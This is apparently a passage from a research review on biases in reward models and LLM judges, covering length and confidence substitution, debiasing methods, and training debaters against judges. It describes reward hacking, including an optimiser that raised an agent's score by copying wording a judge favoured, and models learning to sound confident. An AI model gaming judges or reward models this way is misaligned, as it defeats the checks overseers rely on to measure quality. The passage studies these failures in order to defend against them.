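Content and tone together contribute at most 1.26, less than length's 1.39, so the best judge always picks the longer side. Developers then balance the training data so that the longer side is right half of the time. Length now contributes nothing, but tone outweighs content, so the best judge always picks the more confident side. It passes every test for length bias, but its verdicts still never depend on content. Suppose both debaters then learn to sound certain, so that any small difference in tone is unrelated to who is right. A judge that keeps picking the more confident side is now right 50% of the time, while one that used content alone would be right 60% of the time.

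In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in real training. They trained a small Llama model to raise a reward model's score minus a penalty for each word fragment. The results are averages over four runs per setting.

| Length penalty | Tokens per answer | Stated confidence | Correct on open trivia questions | Correct on multiple-choice questions |
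|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| Moderate | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| Strong | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% |

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Training without the penalty had neither effect. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty encouraged the model to drop hedges because they make answers longer and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower. They did not check directly whether the reward model gave confident answers higher scores. Confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

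They also explain why an ordinary benchmark can miss such a substitution. In their simplest case, the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each with a variance of 1 in the starting model's answers. Let ρ_LC be the correlation between length and confidence in those answers, ρ_LQ the correlation between length and quality, and β the strength with which training holds the model near its starting point. Removing length from the reward changes the trained model's averages by

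change in confidence = −ρ_LC/β,

change in quality = −ρ_LQ/β.

If hedging makes answers longer, the correlation between length and confidence (ρ_LC) is negative, so training a model to give shorter answers raises its confidence. If longer answers tend to be better, it lowers quality. Both correlations depend on the model being trained, so they don't affect scores on a benchmark made of other models' answers. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published remedies and found none with enough evidence to rule out that it had replaced one problem with another.

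Many remedies also depend on a list of cues chosen in advance. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers five, including exclamation marks and bold text. *BiasScope* (2026) searches for biases automatically instead. In Qwen3-8B it found a preference for answers that look precise even when the precision is wrong, though several other biases it found look like a preference for detail under different names. *HARVE* (2026) uses pairs of good and hacked answers to find the directions that separate the two, then removes those directions from the layer that computes a reward model's score. It needed to remove several directions at once, which fits Xu and colleagues' finding that different biases only partly share a mechanism.

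### Training a model against a debiased judge

A judge that passes these tests may still fail when a model is trained to maximise its scores. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) estimated how a learned score depended on length and subtracted none, part or all of that effect before using the score as a reward. With no correction, the trained model's responses became 35% shorter. One partial correction made them 4% shorter and another made them 13% longer. The full correction rewarded length instead of brevity, and responses became 34% longer.

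Lamparth and colleagues found a similar reversal when they retested a published method that subtracts the score expected from an answer's length. They tested five reward models using best-of-N selection, which compares answers to the same question. The average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers to all questions, but rose slightly among answers to the same question, from 0.103 to 0.116. For one reward model, the correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23.

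The method from *One Bias After Another* (2026) did better in the same retest. It removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activity. The correlation within questions moved towards zero for all five reward models, and the selected answers improved for four of them in a comparison adjusted for length.

Rewriting the judge's instructions may give less protection. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser raised an agent's score from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying wording that the judge favoured, without being directed to that weakness. The developers also revised the prompt of a code-quality judge six times, using 54 expert-labelled software projects, but the judge ended up fitting the ten cases they had tuned it on. A warning against confident language could fail in the same way if a debater finds a tone that the warning doesn't describe.

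Training on counterfactual pairs has done better when the reward model has to choose among several answers. The answers RRM picked from sets of 64 averaged 1,770 characters, against 2,992 for the ordinary reward model's picks, and won more often in a comparison that adjusts for length. Crome's choices beat those of an ordinary reward model about twice as often as they lost, whether it chose from 4 answers or 32. But language models judged both comparisons, and they may share some of the biases that the training was meant to remove.

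*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searches for poor answers that the reward model scores highly and adds them to its training data. This made the models harder to hack during reinforcement learning. The method resembles on-policy judge training because the new examples target the model's current weaknesses instead of a fixed list of cues.

None of these experiments trained debaters against the improved judge. Researchers could do this by repeating Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment with an ordinary judge and a debiased one, and tracking how well each judge's verdicts match the answer key as training continues. They would also need to rerun the style and truth tests on the new transcripts, since a debiased judge could stop relying on length and still accept more wrong answers.
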